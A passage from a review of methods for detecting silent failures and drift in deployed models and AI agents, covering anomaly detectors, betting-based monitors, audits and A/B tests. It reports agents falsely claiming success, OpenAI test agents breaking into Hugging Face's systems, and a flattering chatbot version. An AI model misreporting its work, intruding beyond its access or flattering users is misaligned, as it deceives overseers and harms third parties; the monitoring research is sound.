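Some simple detectors have achieved excellent results. Pathak and colleagues recorded runs of two systems, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. A classifier trained on labelled runs was right in 98% of cases for the first system and 95% for the second. A method that learned only from normal runs reached 96% and 90%. (The paper gives the size of the first dataset as 4,275 runs, but its counts of normal and abnormal runs add up to 4,725.)

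These scores depend heavily on how anomalies were defined. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run abnormal if it contained an error, used any agent or tool more than once, or left the path an expert had set. The numbers of tools and steps were among the most useful features, and a repeated tool call raises both. But repetition isn't always a fault, since the shop's agent has to look up two orders if a customer asks about two. In the stock-market test, the classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalies, and the method trained on normal runs missed the same 13. Most of these were short runs that took a wrong path without loops or errors, much like the refund for the wrong order.

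Advani avoided this problem in the customer-service tests by using the database to decide which runs had failed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks, well above any judge's score. Advani also reports that a similar classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the judge's. On the judge's sample, even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only 22% of them. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this flaw. On a second benchmark the AUROC was 0.95, but that dataset contained only failed runs, so the score measures how well false claims of success were separated from admitted failures, a distinction the agents had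 already recorded in a status field.

Naagarajan and Streif found that the number of steps alone separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.72 across 660 runs. Transcript length gave 0.64, but failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline domain and slightly shorter in the retail domain. A better detector, which compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) with those from successful runs, reached 0.79. A similar test gave only 0.62 for failures without any tool error. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations.

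All these detectors compare a run with earlier runs, so the claim about changing systems predicts that they will get worse when something changes. The three studies tested this directly:

| Detector | What changed | AUROC with matching data | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's step-by-step monitor | The model behind the agent | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Advani's word-based classifier | The type of customer service | 0.85 | 0.70 |
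| Naagarajan and Streif's text detector | The model that plays the customer | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector | The model that plays the customer | 0.78 | 0.81 |

After the model changed, Dubey's monitor also flagged 75% of healthy runs, although the tasks and tools were the same. The text detector became almost useless when a different model wrote the customer's messages, even though the agent was the same. The activation detector kept working, so how much such a change affects a detector depends on what it measures. Real customers also change how they write.

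Recalibration helped where researchers tried it. Dubey's monitor reached 0.89 after training on healthy runs of the new model, and the calculation takes less than two seconds. Advani's classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The hard part is finding out which recent runs succeeded, which someone has to do again after each important change.

When failures are rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector is well calibrated. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of alerts would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% if 1% fail. At the 5% failure rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 32 correct alerts and 95 false ones. They therefore recommend using the detector's scores to choose which runs a person reviews first.

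### Odd actions and lack of progress

An engineer might want to monitor an agent's progress as well as its actions. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place. The gripper closes without securing the cup. A monitor that compares the robot's movements with past ones may detect nothing unusual, because the arm moved as it does in a successful grasp. The fault shows only in the outcome, since the cup is still on the table.

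A monitor may also mistake normal behaviour for a fault. A robot may give an object a small push to learn how it responds to force. This helps the robot choose a better grip, but it could look odd to a system that monitors movement. Gao and colleagues emphasise that a robot's actions also change what it observes next. An arm that reaches for a cup may hide it from the camera, so the cup's sudden disappearance from view can be a normal result of the robot's own movement.

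To detect a lack of progress, engineers need a separate sign of success for each stage, such as evidence that the cup is secure in the gripper. Evidence that the cup has moved wouldn't show that it is clean. Engineers also need to decide how long a stage may take without visible progress. A limit based on past tasks can be wrong for a new one, for example if a dirty cup needs to soak.

Software agents can fail in a similar way. In Advani's second benchmark, runs in which the agent falsely claimed success often consisted of repeated, valid requests to read data, such as payment records, with no step that changed anything. If the task was to send a payment, that sequence proves the agent didn't do it, but it may be correct if the task was only to find a figure.

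### How long failures went unnoticed

Published records of agents in continuous use are scarce. Wu documented 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system between April and June 2026, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, which reported no problem during most of these failures. A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of them.

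In the longest case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu later reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12, nobody had thought to check the relevant property. This suggests that missing checks were a bigger problem than outdated baselines. But Wu counted only failures that the automatic checks had missed for a time, so the review can't show how often such checks succeed. Nobody outside the project verified the classification.

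A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first access to Hugging Face's servers to July 11. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that an anomaly detection system had identified the suspicious activity, so anomaly detection worked at the company under attack. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eight days after the intrusion began, and its staff made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20.

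One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several of them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

OpenAI blames the late discovery on missing monitoring and slow escalation, not on an outdated picture of normal behaviour. The company already used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but did not run them on these tests. A change in behaviour did contribute to the incident itself, because the unwanted behaviour had become more common during training. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic,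 because the company has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

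## Can statistical methods single out the harmful changes?

Most of the detectors described so far react to change, whether or not it is harmful. Some researchers instead monitor how often a model is wrong and raise an alarm only when its error rate exceeds a limit. This works well if the correct answers arrive soon after each decision. The method works for almost any kind of change, and engineers can limit the risk of a false alarm for as long as the system runs. When the correct answers aren't available, the monitor has to estimate the error rate, and its estimates can become inaccurate at the same time as the model.

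### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reacts to change, developed at American Express. It splits the training data, data from a reference period and the new data into small batches. It measures how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a new batch, and tests whether the two distances differ on average. Tan and colleagues state that without labels they can detect only drift that involves the inputs.

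Engineers can set the false alarm rate of such a test to 5%, but this figure applies to a single test. If they run an independent test every week and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

If monitoring runs indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain. This is also true of CUSUM, because its threshold controls only the average time between false alarms.

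### A bet that something is wrong

A test martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It is the fortune over time of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and, before each new result, bets that the system is failing. The odds are set so that the gambler neither gains nor loses on average if the system is working properly. If the fortune becomes very large, either the gambler has been extremely lucky or something is wrong with the system.

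The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how unlikely such luck is. If nothing is wrong, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets has at most probability a of ever reaching 1/a dollars. With a = 0.05, the alarm sounds at $20. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20, and let q be the probability of getting there. The average final fortune is then at least 20q dollars. Fair bets can't raise the average above the original $1, so q can't exceed 1/20. The bound holds however long the gambler plays and however often the engineers look at the result.

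The online shop could use such a bet if an employee graded some of the chatbot's answers. Let z be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and suppose the shop tolerates an error rate of ε = 10%. After each graded answer, the monitor updates the fortune:

new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ(z − ε)),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 2, a wrong answer multiplies the fortune by 2.8 and a right one by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is

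0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. If it rises to 30%, the logarithm of the fortune grows by about 0.15 per answer, and the fortune reaches 20 after about 20 graded answers.

Smaller faults take longer to detect. At an error rate of 12%, detection takes roughly 1,400 answers even with the best bet size, and a gambler who kept λ at 2 would usually lose nearly everything. The monitor therefore has to adjust its bets based on the results so far. It can adjust them in any way, as long as it sets each bet before the next result arrives.

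### Monitoring a limit on errors

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this bet to monitor deployed models. They bet against the claim that the expected error stays at or below the limit at every moment. They make no assumption about how the data change, so the inputs, the right answers or both may shift, suddenly or gradually, any number of times.

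This avoids the problem of the outdated baseline, because the monitor compares the error rate with a limit that people have chosen. Unless the chatbot starts to answer badly, the rush of questions after Christmas can't raise the risk of a false alarm above the permitted level. A slow fault can't become part of the standard either, because the limit doesn't move.

The method's main drawback is that it needs the right answer for every decision it counts. A lender that waits 12 to 36 months to learn the outcome of a loan would get a valid alarm years late.

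A long healthy period can also slow detection. Timans and colleagues increase the bet when the average error so far is above the limit and bet nothing when it is below. Suppose the chatbot has a 5% error rate over 10,000 graded answers, and then the rate rises to 30%. The average since the start passes the 10% limit only after another 2,500 answers, and until then the monitor hardly bets. If the monitor averages only the last 50 answers, it starts betting after about ten.

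Ville's guarantee still holds if such a short window affects only the size of the bets, but not if the monitor also discards its old losses. Timans and colleagues warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely when the recent results happen to be misleading.

The tests of the method used three kinds of data, with an error limit of 10% and a 10% risk of ever raising a false alarm. In the first, a model separated familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, whose share grew in steps. The second used satellite images of land use over 16 years, with a model trained on the first 11 years. The third used about 12,000 readings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out. In all three, a simple running average of the errors raised alarms too early in some cases. The betting method kept to its limit on false alarms and raised alarms sooner than the other methods that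 did so, though later than the running average.

The guarantee covers each monitored quantity separately. An engineer who places 1,000 separate bets with a = 0.05 should expect up to 50 false alarms in total if each bet ends at its first alarm, far fewer than the 720 a month in the earlier example of 1,000 hourly checks. The engineer can keep the risk of any false alarm across all 1,000 bets at 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 20,000. Each alarm then needs about 3.3 times as much evidence, since ln(20,000) is about 9.9 and ln(20) is about 3.0.

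### Adapting to a new mix of inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of the same name that tracks how large a model's errors are, not only whether its answers are right or wrong. The monitor estimates how large the errors should be for the current mix of inputs, and raises an alarm when the actual errors don't fit that estimate.

WATCH first measures how far each prediction is from the right answer. It then calculates a conformal p-value, p, which is the share of past errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A run of small values means that the errors have become unusually large. To bet on small values, WATCH multiplies its fortune by 1.5 − p, so p = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4 and p = 0.9 gives 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1. WATCH can also bet on large values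 or not bet, and it divides its fortune among these three options according to past results.

The method described so far is an ordinary conformal test martingale, which can raise an alarm after any change that affects the errors. Prinster and colleagues add weights to allow for input drift. In the earlier lender example, the share of self-employed applicants rose from 20% to 50%. WATCH would count each past error for a self-employed applicant 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times and each past error for a salaried one 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 times. The weighted past errors then show what errors to expect from the new mix. If the self-employed themselves become harder to predict, the new errors no longer match the weighted past errors and the fortune grows.

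In practice, WATCH has to estimate the weights. It runs a second martingale based only on the inputs. When this martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses the classifier to estimate the weights.

The second martingale also helps to find the cause. If only the main one raises an alarm, WATCH attributes the problem to concept drift. If both do, WATCH attributes it to an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An increase in young adult patients would be harmless if the training data contained many of them. A much older group of patients would be an extreme input shift, and a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would cause concept drift. The rule can mislead when a microbe and a new group of patients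 arrive together, because WATCH would then attribute the problem to the change in patients.

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 cases. The model's 90% prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, so Prinster and colleagues counted the change as harmless. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test on images, WATCH raised no alarm for slight and moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70% of the images were severely altered.

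Another measure was how many cases each method needed to detect harmful concept drift. The comparison methods, published by Podkopaev and Ramdas in 2022, track how often the right answer falls outside the predicted range.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% risk of ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 cases between false alarms on average | Error tracking, same limit |
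|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the stricter limit. The gap was much smaller under the looser limit, with no gap on the bike data. WATCH is probably faster partly because it uses the size of every error, whereas the other methods record only whether the right answer was inside the range.

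The drawback of this extra sensitivity is that WATCH reacts to any unexplained change in the errors, including an improvement. In one artificial example, the classifier that estimated the weights was too simple to describe the new inputs. The prediction ranges became wider than necessary, so they contained the right answer more often than before, and WATCH raised an alarm. With a better classifier, it adapted and raised no alarm.

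WATCH can also fail to raise an alarm when a model gets worse. In the lender example, the new mix raises the model's error rate from 8% to 12.5%, but the weights fully account for the increase, so WATCH raises no alarm. It does widen the prediction ranges, which helps a user who looks at them. A bank that uses only the single most likely answer gets no warning that it is making more mistakes. The method of Timans and colleagues would eventually raise an alarm if the bank had set its error limit at 10%.

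The false alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The first four versions of the paper left out a necessary condition, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which a gambler who exploits the order gains an average of 8.3% per bet even though nothing is wrong. For input drift, the theory assumes that cases are independent, so a run of unusual days could cause a false alarm. After WATCH starts to adapt, it also compares every new case with the same stored errors. Prinster and colleagues explain that the guarantee then requires either a fresh set of stored errors for each case or a set large enough to represent past errors almost perfectly.

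### Estimating errors without labels

Both methods need labels for new cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses estimates instead. A second model, trained on past cases with known answers, predicts from an input how large the main model's error will be. This can be easier than predicting the right answer, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the main model handles badly.

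The error estimator doesn't have to be accurate. Amoukou and colleagues use it only to flag cases that probably have large errors. They choose the cut-off for flagging on a separate set of labelled cases. They pick the one that catches the most large errors while keeping the share of flagged cases that actually have small errors to at most 20%.

The monitor then tracks the share of new cases that the estimator flags. Suppose 20% of a bank's past cases had large errors. The estimator flagged 15% of all past cases, made up of 12 percentage points with large errors and 3 with small ones. Later it flags 25% of new cases. The monitor subtracts the 3 points that were flagged wrongly in the past and, say, 3 more for statistical uncertainty, which leaves 19%.

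The cautious version of the alarm rule compares the 19% with the 20% of past cases that had large errors, plus a margin, and raises no alarm. The sensitive version compares it with the 12% that the estimator had correctly flagged, plus a margin, and raises one. The allowance for uncertainty in the new data comes from a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid however often the engineers check it. This range shrinks as cases accumulate, so smaller increases become detectable. But the monitor averages over all cases since deployment, so a fault that starts late takes longer to detect.

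The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the share of cases that the estimator wrongly flags, averaged over the time since deployment, does not rise above its past level. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, this condition held only about half the time. When it failed, the share was often less than 1 percentage point above its past level, so the error in the calculation is usually small.

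### How well the estimates worked

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 artificial shifts in data on house prices, bike rentals, credit and health. They removed most examples of certain groups from the main model's training data so that it would handle those groups badly, then gradually brought the groups back. The sensitive version of their detector found 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler detector that tracked the average estimated error found 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators were poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, so the sorting step helped.

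A shift counted as harmful if the same detector raised an alarm when it had the true errors. The 83% therefore shows how much the method loses by using estimates, not the share of all harmful changes.

Another test used real differences in US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to the years up to 2018. The detector found 48% of the shifts that increased the model's errors, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shifts began after 3,300 cases, and when the detector found one, it took about 430 more cases on average. The detector based on average estimated error found only 1% of the harmful shifts.

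They also compared their method with Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2022. Detectron trains a second classifier to agree with the main model on the training data and disagree with it on new data. It raises an alarm if the two disagree widely on the new data. The table shows results on the health data, where the first 1,300 new cases contained no shift.

| New cases | Harmful shifts found by Detectron | False share of its alarms | Harmful shifts found by Amoukou and colleagues | False share of their alarms |
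|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,500 | 98% | 60% | 67% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

With only the first 1,000 cases, Detectron raised 1,493 false alarms in 1,700 trials, while the other method raised none. Detectron suits a complete batch of data rather than a continuous stream, and the rival method's developers made the comparison. Still, the table shows that engineers have to choose between Detectron, which finds nearly every harmful shift but is wrong in most of its alarms, and a method that misses many shifts but is nearly always right when it raises an alarm.

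### When the estimator fails together with the model

Engineers fit both the error estimator and the main model to past data, so a single change can make both wrong. In the earlier downturn example, the application forms do not change, so the estimator flags the same share of them as before and the monitor raises no alert.

The guarantee of Amoukou and colleagues limits false alarms but not missed faults, so it can hold in the downturn and still be of no use to the bank. As defaults increase, fewer of the flagged loans turn out to have small errors, which makes the assumption behind the guarantee easier to satisfy.

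A change to the shop's returns policy would cause a similar failure. If the chatbot had always answered questions about returns correctly, an estimator trained on its graded answers would predict few errors on those questions. It would still predict few errors after the shop shortened its returns period and the chatbot's old answers became wrong. A rush of questions about returns after Christmas could then lower the estimated error rate while the real one rose.

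The experiments with artificial shifts hardly test this. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing groups only from the main model's training data. The estimator learned from a separate set that apparently still contained those groups, so it could learn from labelled examples that the main model handled them badly. The 83% is good evidence that the method detects when a known weakness becomes more common, but little evidence that it detects new ones.

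The census data are a fairer test because the estimator had seen neither the other states nor the later years. The relationship between a person's circumstances and a $50,000 income probably also varied between states and as wages changed, which would be concept drift. The detector's success rate on these data was only 48%. Part of the difference may have other causes, since even a tiny increase in error counted as harmful and the two tests defined harm differently. But the result is what we would expect if the estimator often failed when the model did.

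WATCH also relies on a fitted model, the classifier that estimates its weights. A bad estimate tends to cause an unnecessary alarm, as in the artificial example, because WATCH still compares expected results with the right answers. Without labels, errors in the estimator go uncorrected. Engineers can check the estimator on a small sample of newly labelled cases, but they can also use that sample to measure the main model's error rate directly.

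### What each method assumes

The table sets out what the methods need and what they can miss.

| Method | What must stay stable | Labels for new cases | What is guaranteed | A fault that would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | The meaning of an error and the tolerated limit | Yes, after each decision | A chosen limit on the risk of ever raising a false alarm, for each monitored quantity | Errors rise from 2% to 9% when the limit is 10% |
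| Prinster and colleagues (WATCH) | The accuracy of the estimated weights | Yes | The same kind of limit, if the weights are right, cases are independent and the stored errors are fresh or very numerous | The model makes more mistakes because difficult cases have become more common |
| Amoukou and colleagues | The share of cases wrongly flagged, which must not rise | No, only for past cases | The same kind of limit, if that share does not rise | Defaults double among applicants whom the estimator considers easy to predict |
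| Tan and colleagues | The mix of inputs, since any change in it can cause an alert | No | An approximate false alarm rate for each single test | The right answers change while the inputs do not |

All four methods miss any fault that the chosen measure of error leaves out. For example, a bet in which each thumbs-down counted as an error would probably have missed the flattery in ChatGPT.

The four papers test their methods on artificial data, images and tables of numbers, not on chatbots or agents. Prinster and colleagues list such systems as future work. The betting method would be easy to apply to them, since it needs only a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. For a chatbot, though, somebody has to decide what makes an answer wrong and then grade enough answers, either by hand or with another model whose mistakes may also change over time.

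## Do checks that do not depend on past behaviour avoid the problem?

Engineers can look for faults without comparing a system with its own past. They can run two versions side by side, ask questions with known answers, write rules in advance or have people check a sample of the system's work. These checks don't rely on a baseline of normal behaviour, which ordinary change can make out of date. But each needs some other standard, such as an answer key or a reviewer's knowledge of a company's returns policy, and somebody has to keep that standard correct.

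### Running two versions at once

Suppose the online shop releases a new version of its chatbot just after Christmas. The rush of returns adds 3 percentage points to the share of conversations transferred to an employee, whichever version answers. A fault in the new version adds 1 point.

| | Week before the release | Week after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 13% |
| New version | Not in use | 14% |

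An engineer who compares the new version with the week before sees a rise of 4 points and can't tell how much of it the fault caused. If the shop assigns each conversation to one of the two versions at random, the rush affects both equally. The difference between the versions is then 1 point, which is the effect of the fault.

This also solves the earlier problem of a tiny fault that raised the complaint rate from 5% to 5.05%. With 1.7 million requests a day, natural daily variation meant that the engineers needed 145 days to find it. If they split the traffic evenly and the daily movements affect both versions alike, each version needs

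2 × 3² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0005² ≈ 3.4 million requests,

which takes about four days.

A canary release limits the harm a fault can do, but sending little traffic to the new version also weakens the evidence. If the shop has 100,000 conversations a week and splits them evenly, the 1-point difference in transfers is 4.6 standard errors after one week. If the new version gets only 1% of the conversations, the difference is less than one standard error after a week and takes about 11 weeks to reach three standard errors.

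The comparison can be misleading when the versions affect each other, which Murphy and Underwood describe as a common difficulty. Both versions of the chatbot transfer customers to the same employees. If the new version transfers too many, all customers wait longer and both versions' ratings drop, so the difference in ratings understates the harm.

Some effects also appear too late for a test to detect. If the chatbot wrongly promises a customer 30 days to return an item, the customer is satisfied until the shop refuses the return, which may happen after a one-week test has ended.

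Finally, both versions can be wrong in the same way. If both still promise the old returns period, they will not differ on that point, however many conversations the engineers compare. The comparison shows only which version does better on the chosen measure, and in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, that was the flattering version.

### Questions with known answers

If engineers repeatedly ask a system the same question, a lasting change in the answers must come from the system. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied this idea to 189 endpoints, the internet addresses at which companies offer language models. The researchers sent a short request to each endpoint every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

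They asked some of the providers about the suspected changes. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The method could therefore flag a possible change but not show whether it was a fault.

Many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them, using "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. The method repeats such a prompt at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour the likelier token more strongly. Suppose a small change in the model would shift two tied tokens from 50:50 to 52.5:47.5 at the ordinary temperature. At one-tenth of that temperature, the same change shifts them to 73:27, so a customer needs about 40 repetitions instead of 3,600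 to detect the shift at three standard errors. The paper describes trials on 131 endpoints and reports that the method costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best methods that use only the output.

A test this sensitive also reacts to harmless changes. To find out whether the answers have become worse, engineers need questions from their own field whose answers they can mark. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that such tests are usually expensive to repeat, which limits how many models and providers they can cover. Murphy and Underwood add that if a provider can't keep quality steady, every customer has to do this testing separately. They compare this to a world where everyone had to test the quality of their own food.

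An answer key can also go out of date. Suppose the shop's test asks how long customers have to return a jumper, and the stored answer is 30 days. If the policy changes, a chatbot that still says 30 days will pass the test and one that gives the new limit will fail. The shop can prevent this by generating the key from the current policy, but then somebody has to know which answers depend on which documents.

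The test also detects only faults that its questions trigger. If a fault affects 1% of all possible questions, a random set of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 18%. The test cannot detect a fault that appears only under conditions it never creates. For example, a test that always starts a new session would never have found the deletion bug in Claude Code, which affected only resumed sessions.

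### Rules stated in advance

Some requirements don't depend on past behaviour. The shop's agent must never refund more than the customer paid, and the order must belong to the customer who asks. Software can check both conditions before any money leaves the account. These checks have no detection delay, and a rush of returns doesn't cause false alarms. Onnes considers monitoring especially helpful for systems that keep learning, because their response to the same input can change.

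The difficulty is writing the rules, which people have to supply in Onnes's framework. The monitor only checks whether the outputs comply. A usable rule states what must happen, to whom it applies and when. "Lending decisions must be fair" isn't usable until somebody has decided what fairness requires.

Rules also describe only part of what people want. Onnes defines intended behaviour as output that is both accurate and in line with the rules. If a customer has two orders at the same price, the agent can refund the wrong one without breaking either of the shop's rules. A rule can also be too strict, for instance when a manager has approved a goodwill payment on top of the refund.

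A fixed limit may also react late, like the 130°C alarm on the ship motors, which caught every simulated fault but gave little warning.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct check is to pick cases at random and find out whether the system handled them correctly. The sample reflects this week's mix of customers, so input drift can't distort the result. If the reviewers use the current returns policy, they also find concept drift.

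Sample size limits what such an audit can detect. Suppose employees check 300 of the chatbot's answers a week and the error rate is normally 5%. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 1.26 percentage points.

A rise to 10% is about four standard errors. If the shop raises an alert at three standard errors (27 or more wrong answers), it has about a 75% chance of noticing the rise in the first week. A rise to 5.5% is 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. For that difference to equal three standard errors, the employees would have to check 17,100 answers, which would take more than a year.

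Audits can also miss rare faults. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a weekly sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing one. Audits also take time. At five minutes per answer, checking 300 answers takes 25 hours. An audit can't help when nobody can yet know the right answer, such as whether a loan with years left to run will be repaid.

### Choosing which cases to check

If errors are rare, most labels in a random sample confirm that the model was right. Engineers can learn more from the same number of labels by checking doubtful cases more often.

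Suppose a model has low confidence in 10% of its cases and gets 4% of those wrong, but only 0.1% of the others. The overall error rate is 0.49%, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two or three errors. If the engineers instead take half of the sample from the low-confidence group, they have to correct for over-representing it by giving each error in that group a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each error in the other group a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The standard error of the estimated error rate drops from 0.31 to 0.22 percentage points, about the same as from a random sample twice the size.

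This choice relies on past knowledge of where the model fails, which can become outdated. Suppose the world changes and the model is now wrong in 3% of the cases where it is confident. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for a plain random sample. Outdated knowledge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every case still has some chance of being selected. It can bias the label-free error estimates in the previous section.

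Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a refined version of this method on six datasets. In the results they highlight, it was between 1.4 and 9.3 times as efficient as random sampling. For example, 500 chosen labels were as useful as about 3,200 random ones on a proprietary dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, but only as useful as about 700 on credit data with an error rate of 19%. They drew all their samples from fixed datasets, however, and left changing data to future work.

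### Detecting drift with few labels

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a method developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson to get more use from a small number of labels. CDSeer sorts the latest 1,000 cases into groups of similar ones and asks an expert to label one case from each group. It copies each label to the rest of the group, assuming that similar cases have the same answer, and trains a second model on them. If this model and the main one start to disagree more often, CDSeer raises an alert.

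The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that also uses only some of the labels, and with the Page-Hinkley test, which received all of them. Each dataset contains two cases of concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, so a monitor that uses no labels would have missed them.

| Data | Method | Cases labelled | Alerts that were correct | Drifts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network routers | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
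| | ECHO | 48% | 14% | 100% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 71% | 100% |
| Artificial (SEA) | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 62% | 80% |
| Artificial (Sine) | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| | ECHO | 0.03% | 100% | 50% |
| | CDSeer | 0.6% | 48% | 80% |

On a month of router data, CDSeer made 80 label requests to the expert and ECHO made 22,459. CDSeer's results are good for so few labels, but each dataset had only two drifts, so the percentages are based on very few events. On three other datasets without known drifts, Pham and colleagues treated the Page-Hinkley test's alerts as the correct answers, and only 15% to 30% of CDSeer's alerts matched them.

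Another way to save labels is to request them only when something looks suspicious. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, a 2026 paper on recognising devices from their network traffic, the labelling rate rises and falls with the amount of drift detected. This reduced labelling from 0.1% to 0.083% of the traffic, while the F1 score fell only from 0.897 to 0.893.

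But checking against labels can still miss a change in the right answers if the decision to request labels depends on the inputs. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes methods that request labels only after a label-free test raises an alarm. On an artificial dataset in which the right answers changed but the inputs did not, these methods requested no labels and found no drift.

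Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, measures both sides of this trade-off. If engineers label one case in 100, a fault that begins just after a label goes unchecked for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that when labels are scarce and false alarms must be very rare, any rule that decides when to label from earlier labels alone has a worst-case delay of at least about

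ln(A)/h + 1/b,

where A sets how rare false alarms must be, h is the average evidence from one labelled case, and b is the share of cases labelled in normal operation. The second term is the wait for the next label. Cao discloses that language models helped to develop the proofs, but the experiments show the same pattern.

In those experiments, a model trained on Californian census data predicted people's incomes in other states. When a harmful change also shifted the inputs and b was 1%, a monitor that used the inputs to decide when to label detected the change after about 1,100 to 2,000 cases. The best rule based on earlier labels took about 3.5 times as long, and at least 12 times as long when b was 0.2%.

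When only the right answers changed, the order reversed. With b at 1%, the monitor triggered by inputs failed to find the change within 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs. A rule based on earlier labels found it in all 500 runs, after about 4,900 cases on average, and a combination of the two found it in all 500 after about 9,600.

Harmless changes can also use up the labelling budget. Inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from Californian inputs by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota, compared with 17.1% in California. Cao's input-triggered monitor requested more than 99% of the labels in DC, even though the model made fewer errors there than in California.

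A fault may also affect only one kind of case. With 20 random labels at a time, a fault confined to 1% of cases has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) therefore label some cases near earlier large errors and the rest in areas that nobody has checked for a long time. They recommend using 20% to 50% of the labels for the neglected areas. Otherwise, the monitor would mostly recheck known weaknesses and could miss a new fault elsewhere.

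### What users report

Users see the system under real conditions, including ones that no test creates. Murphy and Underwood say that feedback from actual use, such as clicks and repeated queries, is the only method known for sure to work, although they dislike that it leaves quality control to the customers.

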